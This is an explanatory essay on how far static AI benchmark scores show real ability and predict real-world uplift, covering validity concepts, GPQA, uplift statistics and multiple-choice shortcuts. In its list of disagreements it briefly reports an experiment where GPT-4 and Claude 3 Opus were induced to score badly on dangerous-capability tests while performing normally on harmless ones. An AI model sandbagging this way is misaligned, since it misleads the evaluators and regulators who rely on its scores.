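# Static capability tests for AI models: what their scores show and whether they predict real-world use

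## What static capability tests are and what makes a score valid

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as opposed to how it tends to behave. One common kind is the static test, in which an evaluator gives the model each item in a fixed set, with no human user involved, and grades the answers against an answer key or automatic checks. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right. A benchmark is a published test that people use to compare models by score, and many benchmarks are static tests.

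The items usually take one of two forms. One is the multiple-choice question, as in this invented example: how many times higher is the concentration of hydrogen ions at pH 3 than at pH 5? (A) 2, (B) 20, (C) 100, (D) 1,000. The answer is C, since each step on the pH scale is a factor of ten. The grading program checks only the letter, so a model gets the same score whether it calculates the answer, remembers the question from its training data or guesses correctly.

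The other form is a short programming task. For example, the model might have to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. A grading program then runs the model's code on inputs whose correct outputs the test's author has already worked out. For the list 3, 1, 2 the function should return 2, and for the list 5, 5, 4 it should return 4. A function that just sorts the list from largest to smallest and returns the second item would get the first list right but would wrongly return 5 for the second. If the author had forgotten to include a list with a repeated number, this function would have passed.

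Tests like these are cheap to run and easy to repeat because nobody has to recruit participants. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which recommends automated benchmarks to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but adds that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". Benchmarks can also affect a developer's legal duties, because Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names them among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models face much heavier obligations.

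### GPQA and "graduate-level reasoning"

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in those fields wrote the questions. The benchmark is intended for research on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are.

Developers also use GPQA for another purpose, as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its results table gave a GPQA score of 87% as the evidence in the row for graduate-level reasoning. Other developers do the same, as Reuel (2025), a Stanford researcher who studies evaluation methods, pointed out in the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*

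A score of 87% on GPQA means about 390 right answers out of 448. Reuel compared three very different claims that someone might base on those same answers: that the model has graduate-level reasoning, that it can write a research paper, or that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel considered the first claim much too broad, because GPQA covers only three fields, uses only multiple-choice questions and does not necessarily test reasoning at all.

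A multiple-choice physics question can take a page of working, and nothing in the format prevents a model from doing that work, but the score does not distinguish a model that worked out the answer from one that remembered it. The complaint about coverage is harder to answer than the one about reasoning. Graduate students in chemistry spend their time choosing problems, running experiments and finding out why the experiments failed, and GPQA has no items on any of that.

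### From the score to the world

Few people care about a benchmark score for its own sake. A hospital wants to know whether its doctors will make better diagnoses. A government may want to know whether an amateur with bad intentions could get further with a model than without one. To get from a score to answers of this kind, one has to reason along a chain with four steps:

1. Score: the model got a certain share of these items right.
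2. Ability: the model has the skill that the items sample.
3. Performance of a person using the model: people do a task better with the model than they would have done without it.
4. Outcome in the world: patients recover sooner, software fails less often, or an attack becomes more likely.

Lucky guesses, faulty answer keys and chance in the choice of questions can all distort a score. On a test of 448 questions, a score of 87% has a 95% margin of sampling error of about three percentage points either way, by the usual formula, so a rival model at 85% may be just as good. In its report AI 800-3, NIST proposed handling this uncertainty with a statistical model that estimates generalized accuracy, the expected accuracy on the wider pool of questions that the test's questions come from. The method also estimates how hard each question is. NIST tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks,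 and it measured the uncertainty more efficiently than the simpler methods in use.

An exact score may still be poor evidence of ability. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, can raise a score above the model's real skill. Weak elicitation can make a score too low. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Even with these faults fixed and a perfect answer key, a test can measure the wrong thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that reliable benchmarks are only a means to what evaluators want, which is a reliable estimate of the capability.

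Even if a model has the ability a test measures, people must still be able to use it. They have to ask the right question, supply the facts the model needs, notice when an answer is wrong and carry out the model's advice. A model that diagnoses well from a complete written case may do badly with a patient who forgets to mention the important symptom. Experts who already perform a task almost perfectly may also have no room to improve. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of standards for experiments on people who use AI, states that a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks. A static test involves no users, so it cannot measure a model's effect on them, whereas a randomized trial can. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call benchmarks on their own poor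 predictors of later effects, especially on tasks of economic or strategic importance.

A tool that improves performance in a study may change nothing outside it. Study tasks tend to be short and well defined, while professional work is often open-ended, shared among colleagues and spread over days. Volunteers may try harder because the tool is new, and the effect may fade in a month. The tool may also speed up a step that isn't the bottleneck. A programmer who writes functions twice as fast will not deliver software any sooner if every change waits a week for review.

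### Content, construct, predictive and external validity

Psychologists have worried about inferences like these for most of a century, and AI evaluators now use their vocabulary. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is a useful guide to it. The paper starts from a 1955 remark by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." On this view, we can't say whether GPQA is valid until we state what we want to infer from it.

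The further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the more evidence it needs. Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate this with a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its scores are reasonable evidence that it can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. They call textbook accuracy a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, and mathematical reasoning a construct, an abstract ability that evaluators can measure only through proxies.

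They do not use the four-step chain from score to outcome, but their main terms fit onto it easily.

*Content validity*, which concerns the inference from score to ability, is the degree to which the items cover everything relevant to the claim. GPQA has fairly good content validity for claims about multiple-choice questions in its three sciences, because specialists wrote the items and do far better on them than non-specialists. The choice of specialists may still have left some subfields thinly covered. GPQA also leaves out most of what would be relevant to a claim about science in general.

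*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. When that ability is abstract, the validity of a score depends mostly on construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues divide it into three requirements. The test should reflect the parts that make up the ability (structural validity), its scores should agree with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and they should not simply follow tests of something else (discriminant validity). Looking only at the evidence in the original GPQA paper, they found that GPQA had not been shown to meet any of the three as a test of general reasoning. In particular, that evidence did not show that the scores reflect scientific reasoning rather than specialist knowledge and memory.

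Agreement between tests is the easiest of these to check. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that if two teams independently build good tests of the same skill, the scores should correlate strongly. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but meeting it is only weak evidence that the tests measure that skill. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a paper on translated benchmarks, reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a strong general factor across 591 language models, meaning that models that do well on one test tend to do well on most of them. Two supposed tests of reasoning could therefore correlate strongly even if both mostly measured knowledge. Evidence that a test can distinguish one ability from another is more useful but harder to get.

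*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a score forecasts a separate outcome that matters. When a score has it, one can forecast users' performance or an outcome in the world directly from the score, without a theory of what connects them. Universities use admission tests this way when they rely on the correlation with later grades, whether or not the tests measure intelligence. Salaudeen and colleagues accept the same reasoning for AI. If olympiad scores reliably predicted accuracy in college linear algebra, they would be a valid guide to it, even if nobody could define "mathematical reasoning".

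Testing whether a score predicts real-world outcomes requires data on those outcomes. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence of predictive validity in the original GPQA paper. In medicine, *Gold vs. Translation* describes work from 2025 in which high scores on medical-exam benchmarks did not predict how well models handled real clinical records.

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those tested. Any inference beyond the test conditions depends on it. For example, a GPQA score may not hold for the same questions without the four answer options. External validity is needed most when inferring real-world outcomes from how people performed in a study, because the people, the work and often the model version all change at once.

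Salaudeen and colleagues add *consequential validity*, which concerns what happens when people act on a score. A company that read GPQA as a test of general reasoning might replace staff with a system unfit for their work.

Papers use validity terms differently. Some machine-learning papers use "external validity" to mean agreement between two tests of one ability. Others treat construct validity as covering all of validity, including prediction. Salaudeen and colleagues separate construct validity from prediction, which is useful in practice because a score can predict an outcome without measuring any well-defined ability.

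They acknowledge a large gap in their framework. Properly validating a claim about a construct requires what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network, a map of how abstract abilities relate to each other and to things one can observe. Psychologists have such maps for human intelligence, but there is no agreed map for AI models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* works through an example using a standard map of human cognitive abilities, but a model's abilities may not divide up the same way. Until researchers settle how they do divide, claims that a model "has graduate-level reasoning" will rest partly on guesswork about what the phrase means.

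### Uplift and how to calculate it

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Inferring from a model's ability that it will improve people's performance is a claim about uplift, which can only be measured against a comparison group. In safety studies, this group usually has ordinary internet access and no AI tools, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Keeping the group from using AI is getting harder, because search engines now return AI-written answers and participants can use commercial models at home. If the comparison group does get help from AI, the measured uplift may be too small.

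The word "uplift" causes some confusion because it suggests that access to AI improves performance. Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some studies have found no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral "treatment effect". "Uplift" is still in common use, however, and is harmless as long as readers remember that it can be zero or negative.

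The three standard ways to express uplift when each participant either succeeds or fails come from medicine, where "risk" means the probability of an event, even a welcome one. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical trials, teaches them using a table with two rows and two columns. In an invented example, 200 volunteers each have an hour to repair a broken spreadsheet, half with an AI model and the internet and half with the internet alone.

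| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the model | a = 60 | b = 40 | 100 |
| Without the model | c = 40 | d = 60 | 100 |

The risk difference subtracts one success rate from the other:

a/(a + b) − c/(c + d) = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

The risk ratio divides one rate by the other:

[a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5

The odds ratio does the same with odds, the number of successes for each failure:

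(a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (60/40) ÷ (40/60) = 2.25

All three figures describe the same experiment, so a headline could use "20 percentage points", "50% more likely" or "2.25 times the odds". The odds ratio misleads most often. Cochrane's handbook warns that readers often mistake it for a risk ratio and so overstate the effect. In the spreadsheet example, a reader who made that mistake would take a 50% increase for a 125% increase. The two ratios are nearly equal when success is rare. With 6 successes in 100 against 4 in 100, the risk ratio is again 1.5 and the odds ratio is about 1.53.

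In the rare case, a risk ratio of 1.5 represents a difference of two percentage points, compared with twenty in the earlier case. Readers therefore cannot judge a ratio without knowing how often people succeed unaided. If two thirds of them do, the risk ratio cannot exceed 1.5, however good the model is. If none of them do, as can happen with very hard tasks, both ratios require division by zero and only the risk difference can be calculated.

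### How much evidence benchmark papers offer

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of whether benchmark designers check any of this. The review started with 46,114 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for papers that mention benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out papers that did not test what language models can do, reported no results or needed inputs such as audio, which left 522. Finally, 29 expert reviewers cut these to 445 by hand.

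A reviewer filled in a codebook for each paper, recording the phenomenon the benchmark targets, the task used to measure it, the scoring rule, and the designers' claims. The team had 46 of the papers reviewed twice. Agreement between the two reviews averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is moderate agreement, so the percentages are better read as estimates than as exact counts.

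Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Even this figure is generous, because a paper counted if the benchmark's designers gave their own assessment of validity, which could be an argument that the design captured users' intentions better.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. In the rest, readers can't tell whether a two-point lead is real or due to chance. Reuel had earlier scored several popular benchmarks against 46 best practices and reported the same fault in almost all of them.

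Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they were testing, but experts dispute 47.8% of those definitions. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Designers took all their items from whatever datasets were easy to get in 12.3% of cases, and some of them in another 27.0%, which is a poor way to achieve content validity.

On external and predictive validity, Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, but their appendix suggests that the true share is much lower. The 31.2% appears to include 119 benchmarks that reviewers only judged realistic in themselves. Reviewers recorded an actual comparison only 23 times.

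The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those published in specialist journals. It also leaves out GPQA, because its designers presented it at a different conference. It is unknown whether the missing benchmarks are better or worse than those in the sample.

Bean and colleagues close with eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the phenomenon precisely, including what the test leaves out.
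2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else. A model that knows the answer may still lose marks over a strict output format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. Questions from an exam that bans calculators, for instance, have numbers that make the arithmetic easy.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused dataset.
5. Prepare for contamination by checking for it and by keeping some items private.
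6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the target ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the claim to construct validity, from the definition through to the score.

Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems that its designers presented as a test of informal reasoning. The designers wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them and reported how much scores varied between runs. They did not analyse the errors or keep any problems private, and models later did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They add that anyone who wants to use it as a measure of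 logical reasoning should first explain how such reasoning relates to performance on these questions.

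## Three views of what a static score is worth

Most people who study benchmarks would accept a conclusion as narrow as the one about GSM8K, but they disagree about what else a score can show. Some researchers think flawed scores still provide a lot of information, especially in comparisons across many models or many tests. Others think no fixed set of questions can support claims about general ability or real-world effects, and some of them want evaluators to run experiments with people using the models. Still others blame poorly built tests and think better ones would fix much of the problem. These views are closer than they sound, and several researchers hold parts of more than one.

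### Imperfect scores that still carry information

The most practical case for keeping benchmarks comes from people who build them. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast episode from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the engineer Tom Adamczewski argued that people want to know what a new model can do and whether it beats the last one, and benchmarks give them an answer. Adamczewski's reply to anyone who lists the flaws of benchmarks was "think about how unhappy you'd be if you had nothing at all." Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, was more optimistic. Burnham thought that benchmarks may answer a shrinking share of the questions people have about AI, but that the total amount we learn from them is growing because there is more to find out about more capable models.

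Burnham also played down saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high on a test that it no longer separates them. Burnham estimated that GPQA, released in late 2023, did not saturate until the winter of 2025, even though models trained to reason at length arrived in between. Burnham added that even a test that models score very high on the day it is released is informative, because it turns a vague impression of progress into a measured result.

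In Epoch's own MirrorCode benchmark, a model receives the documentation of a command-line program and a copy that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that gives exactly the same output. Adamczewski meant the benchmark to be very hard, but before its release models had already rebuilt a document converter whose original runs to about 16,000 lines of code. He guessed that the job would take an unaided engineer several weeks. MirrorCode had partly failed as a test meant to stay difficult. The result was still useful because it showed that models can finish very large programming jobs when the specification is exact, although much professional programming starts from a vague request.

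Epoch AI also argues that scores on different tests rise and fall together. Its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which relies on this pattern to combine many benchmarks into one number. The index lets Epoch compare models released years apart and check whether progress has sped up.

Epoch offers two explanations for the pattern and does not choose between them. Companies may work on each subject separately, perhaps by buying training data for each, so that every score goes up with every release. Or there may be one underlying factor, something like general intelligence in people. High scores are evidence about jobs that no benchmark covers if there is a general factor, but they are weak evidence about subjects nobody trained for if companies improve one subject at a time.

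In the same article, Epoch reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it keeps secret. Developers are unlikely to have trained on that game, so the result counts against the piecemeal explanation. Epoch is less sure that such gains extend to work whose results are hard to verify. It also acknowledges that most benchmarks so far cover narrow tasks, and that some developers engage in "benchmaxxing", chasing high scores while their models lag in the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

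#### What Moritz Hardt defends

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends a more exact claim in an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, and in a later book of the same title, Hardt (2025). Hardt begins the essay by listing the usual complaints about benchmarks (they reward gaming, exaggerate what models can do, carry social biases and rely on badly paid labour) and then writes, "All of this is true."

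Hardt defends the ranking of models. The evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s, when researchers competed on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Many tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and ships. Rankings on the two largely agree. Researchers later built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data. It matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed as much as possible. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

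Models' scores changed from one dataset to another, even when the datasets were similar. If one image classifier scores 90% and another 85%, Hardt's evidence suggests that the first will also do better on other pictures, but not that it will get 90% of them right. An engineer can use this to choose between two designs, but a hospital still can't tell whether the better one is good enough to use.

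Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), says in its introduction that he considers benchmarks, in the magazine's words, "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt's own phrase for them is "the mistake that made machine learning", because under statistical theory, test data should be locked in a vault, and researchers put it on the internet. In the essay, his worries about today's benchmarks concern the stability of rankings, which is what made ImageNet useful.

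One worry is that some models are better prepared for a test than others. Language models train on much of the internet, so nobody outside the company that built a model knows how much it has practised on material like the test. A worse model may score higher because it has practised more. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports both the concern and the remedy. It cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that rankings of language models often differ substantially between related tasks and that equal preparation makes the rankings more similar. The paper's own method, which needs no separate training data, had the same effect on rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of mathematics problems.

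This finding and Epoch's finding that scores move together can both be true. Scores can correlate closely across models of widely varying ability while the few models near the top change places from test to test. Unfortunately, buyers usually choose among those top models. Hardt's remedy also addresses a slightly different question from the buyer's, because a buyer gets the model as it comes, including any training that prepared it for the test.

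Another worry is that leaderboards now combine many tasks into one ranking, which causes the same trouble as combining votes in an election. Hardt points out that adding weak models to a popular benchmark can change the order of the leaders. For example, suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position on five tasks. Model A beats model B on three of them, so A averages 1.4 and B averages 1.6. Adding a weak model C, which comes last on those three tasks but between B and A on the other two, changes A's positions to 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, an average of 1.8. B's average is still 1.6, so B takes the lead, though neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the raw scores would prevent this, but it would treat a point on one task as worth the same as a point on another.

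Finally, models are overtaking the people who write and mark the tests. Models can mark one another's work, but they are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct for this bias using a few human-checked answers. But even the best method reduces the human checking by at most half when the model being tested is at least as good as the model judging it. An answer key removes the need for a judge, but someone has to know the answers to write it.

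Hardt's case for rankings is therefore strongest when models have had equal preparation and are compared on a single task. Most scores that companies advertise today do not come from such comparisons.

### Finite tests and general claims

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title and main argument from a Sesame Street book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. After visiting rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues think it is just as absurd to present a benchmark as a test of "language understanding" or "visual understanding", because particular people chose its items for their own reasons, and success on those items cannot establish a general ability.

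Raji and colleagues looked at two famous benchmarks and found that the designers of neither one had derived their items from a theory of the ability being tested. The argument would be weaker if they had. GLUE is a set of English-language tasks meant to measure general language understanding. Its designers collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then narrowed the list largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and awkward file formats. ImageNet's designers took their categories almost unchanged from a dictionary-like database of English words. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

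Raji and colleagues also object to averaging scores over unlike tasks. They quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, while someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat would want 99% or more. An average of the two accuracies would not show whether either was high enough.

They worried most about marketing. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that one of its models had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI." If anything, companies now have more control over such claims. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that the main place for comparing models has moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blogs, where developers choose which benchmarks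 to highlight.

Raji and colleagues want benchmark designers to test concrete tasks with a stated context. They reject the idea of repairing general benchmarks, since the cure for Grover's museum "is not to add more rooms". For broader questions they recommend other ways of examining a system, such as analysing its errors or removing one component at a time to see what each contributes, but none that involve watching people use it.

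I find the argument convincing against the claims it was aimed at, but it proves less than it may seem to. All tests are finite. A driving test covers only a few streets, but we let people who pass it drive across the country because we have some evidence that passing is associated with driving safely elsewhere. A benchmark could earn the same trust with similar evidence. Epoch's correlations are a start, but they mostly relate benchmarks to other benchmarks rather than to real-world use.

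In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) examined about 100 studies critical of benchmarks. The studies date from 2014 to 2024, and more than half are from 2023 or later. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, ranging from poor documentation and gaming to commercial pressure and risks that nobody has thought to test for. They started from well-known critiques, followed the citations and kept only work mainly about the faults of benchmarks, so the review shows how many kinds of fault exist but not how common each one is.

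One image model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays very accurately was actually detecting chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images that showed them. Another study compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted from AI. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the tasks that clinicians wanted most urgently had no benchmark at all. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are "currently ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily) carry the burden" of the safety assurance that policymakers want. Their conclusion still allows benchmarks to be one source of evidence among several.

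### Measuring harmful uplift instead

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want safety researchers to rely more on measuring harmful capability uplift, which is how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Their basic experiment compares people working without AI, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only arm shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's answer.

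Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio, U, of people's performance with the model to their performance without it. When each person either succeeds or fails, U is the risk ratio. If nobody succeeds without the model but some people do with it, they count U as infinite and treat this as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new capability. They suggest designing studies to have a 95% chance of detecting a true ratio of 5 or more.

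The limits of the risk ratio matter more when it serves as an alarm. An alarm set at 5 could never go off for a task that 30% of people complete unaided. But if one of 20 people with the model succeeds by luck, and none of 20 without it do, U is infinite.

Studies of people also require inference. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they must use a safe substitute and argue that it resembles the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, and checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones, but they have not yet tested this method. The existing evidence is also limited. Of the nine public evaluations of harmful uplift they list, four gave no sample size and only one released its data.

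Human studies take months, while new models arrive much faster. Vaccaro and colleagues would therefore use static tests to fill the gaps, by forecasting uplift from benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is a weight that researchers estimate from earlier human studies. A high forecast would trigger a new study. The plan is sensible, but nine evaluations with different tasks and scoring rules are far too few to estimate the weights. If benchmark scores all rise together, it will also be hard to tell which benchmarks predict which danger.

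### Faults that better design could repair

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) observe in *BetterBench* that some benchmarks are much better made than others. They interviewed more than 20 people, including policymakers, developers and researchers, and combined the answers with published advice to produce a list of 46 good practices. Fourteen concern design, including defining the ability being tested, explaining how the task reflects it, involving experts in the field, and reporting how well humans and random guessing do. The rest include providing working code, documentation and a way for users to report errors.

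At least two members of the team scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per practice. The team regards an average of 10 as reasonably good. Design averaged just under 11, but implementation, which covers code and measures against contamination, averaged only 6.2. Seventeen benchmarks came without an easy way to reproduce the published results, and another four allowed it only in part. Fourteen reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of statistical uncertainty. Many of these faults would take little effort to fix.

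MMLU, a widely used set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, got the lowest quality score, 5.5, while GPQA got 11.0. Developers had been reporting results on the two side by side without mentioning the difference in quality.

GPQA's good score of 11.0 on the checklist doesn't show that it measures general reasoning, and Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence in the original GPQA paper that it does. Reuel and colleagues left construct validity (whether a test measures what it claims to measure) out of their scoring because judging it would take detailed work by specialists in each field. They describe their checklist as a minimum standard and acknowledge that a designer could collect points by meeting the easy criteria.

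In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, which discusses their review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Hafner and colleagues argue more ambitiously that construct validity itself can improve. In their account, evaluators once measured simple things, such as whether a program could read handwritten digits, and now try to measure "reasoning" and "harmlessness" with methods that have not advanced enough. They suggest, for example, that if a test requires answers in a strict data format, its designers should also test formatting separately to see how many marks models lose because of it.

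They also think that several precisely defined benchmarks together can support a larger claim than any one of them. Raji and colleagues disagree, and would compare this to adding rooms to a museum that claims to hold everything. The strength of the combined evidence depends largely on which benchmarks are included. A chemistry exam, a test of reading graphs and a test of planning experiments would together be better evidence of a model's ability to do chemical research than three chemistry exams. Those tests would still not cover what happens when an experiment goes wrong in the lab.

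### Where the views overlap and where they part

None of these researchers thinks that a high score proves general ability. Burnham claims only that models that do well on GPQA will also do well on similar questions. Vaccaro and colleagues, who want far more human studies, call static benchmarks "essential". Reuel and colleagues say that most benchmarks can only compare models with one another, which is close to Hardt's point about rankings. Eriksson and colleagues ask for standard ways to judge which benchmarks can be trusted, and BetterBench is an attempt at one.

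Five disagreements remain, and evidence can help with all of them:

1. Do the items measure the ability that people read into the score? Raji and colleagues think this is impossible for very general abilities. Bean, Hafner and colleagues think that careful definitions and combinations of tests can get closer.
2. Do people do better work with a high-scoring model? Vaccaro and colleagues think that only experiments with people can establish this. Epoch hopes that its index will turn out to track real-world impact, perhaps even revenue, but has not shown that it does.
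3. Do scores predict how models will do on other work? Hardt's evidence supports stable rankings for image classifiers and casts doubt on them for language models. The forecasting plan of Vaccaro and colleagues needs a stronger link still, between test scores and what users achieve.
4. Does it help to have experts write the questions? BetterBench gives credit for involving them, and Burnham thinks that expert review helped GPQA last. The study of clinicians' needs suggests that experts may be more valuable earlier on, when someone has to decide which tasks to test.
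5. What decision depends on the score? A programmer choosing between two models needs only to know which is better. A regulator needs to know whether a model is dangerous, and mistakes in one direction cost much more than in the other. Even a low score may not settle the matter, since Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on harmless ones.

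## Does a right multiple-choice answer show the ability?

Multiple-choice questions are well suited to checking whether test items measure the ability that people infer from a score. Researchers can hide the question, change its numbers or correct its answer key, and see how the score changes. These experiments show that right answers can come from luck, clues in the options or memory, and that models lose marks for correct answers when the answer key is wrong.

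### Guessing and elimination

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. Its expected score is:

score = k + (1 − k)g

If a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions on a four-option test and guesses blindly on the rest, it will score 40% + 60% × 0.25 = 55% on average. If it can rule out two wrong options on each question it doesn't know, half its guesses will be right and its average score will rise to 70%.

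Rearranging the formula gives k = (score − g)/(1 − g). Anthropic reported a GPQA score of 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. This implies that the model could answer about 83% of the questions without guessing if it guessed blindly on the rest, or 74% if it could always rule out two options. Guessing adds less to high scores because fewer questions are left to guess.

The formula simplifies by treating knowledge as all or nothing. A model that can rule out two options has partial knowledge, and whether that should count depends on the claim the score is used to support. Narrowing a diagnosis to two diseases helps a doctor, who can order a test to decide between them, but narrowing a choice to two reagents does little for a technician if the wrong one will ruin the sample.

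Models do sometimes find the right option by eliminating the others. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the right option with "None of the above". A model that had worked out the answer should have chosen the new option, but apart from two versions of GPT-4o, the models of that time did so in at most 48.5% of cases. A model can also get a calculation slightly wrong and still reach the right answer by picking the nearest option, as *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) describes.

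A select-all format makes a correct guess much less likely. If any combination of n options can be correct, there are 2ⁿ possible answers, so a blind guess among four options has a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The model that knows 40% of the answers would then score about 44% instead of 55%. The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, uses this kind of format. The drawback is that a model gets no credit for judging three of the four statements correctly.

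### Clues in the options

A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question has a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly only if the options look equally plausible, and often they don't. Researchers can check whether the options give the answer away by showing a model the options without the question.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) includes 1,273 four-option biology questions, which experts wrote as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of them right. They also gave three open models only the answer options, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three models answered correctly on 405 of the biology questions (31.81%).

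O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from their models' training data and needed a trustworthy test of whether this kept the models from learning the subject. For comparison, they trained a small model on unfiltered data. It scored 52.79% on the whole test, 73.33% on the 405 questions with obvious clues and 43.20% on the other 868. The guessing formula, with g at 0.25, suggests that the model could answer 37% of the whole test without guessing, but only 24% of the questions without obvious clues.

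Still, the 405 questions measure some knowledge. One asks about an enzyme in the influenza virus. The right option describes how the virus copies its genome, and a model that knows basic virology could recognise it as the most likely answer without seeing the question. It is also the longest option, so a model could choose it for its length alone. In the filtering experiment, the model with the most heavily filtered training data scored 24 points lower than the unfiltered model on the 405 questions, but only about 9 points lower on the others. Removing biology from the training data should not stop a model from picking the longest option, so much of the success on the 405 questions probably came from knowing biology.

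In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) distinguish between taking a shortcut and inferring the missing question from the options. For example, a model sees four options, of which only "soda can" names a drink. It might choose the can as the odd one out, or it might notice that the other three items are hard to recycle and work out the question. The researchers asked models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted a shortcut only when the answer was right and the guessed question was wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, this rule cut the share of suspect questions from 83% to 6%.

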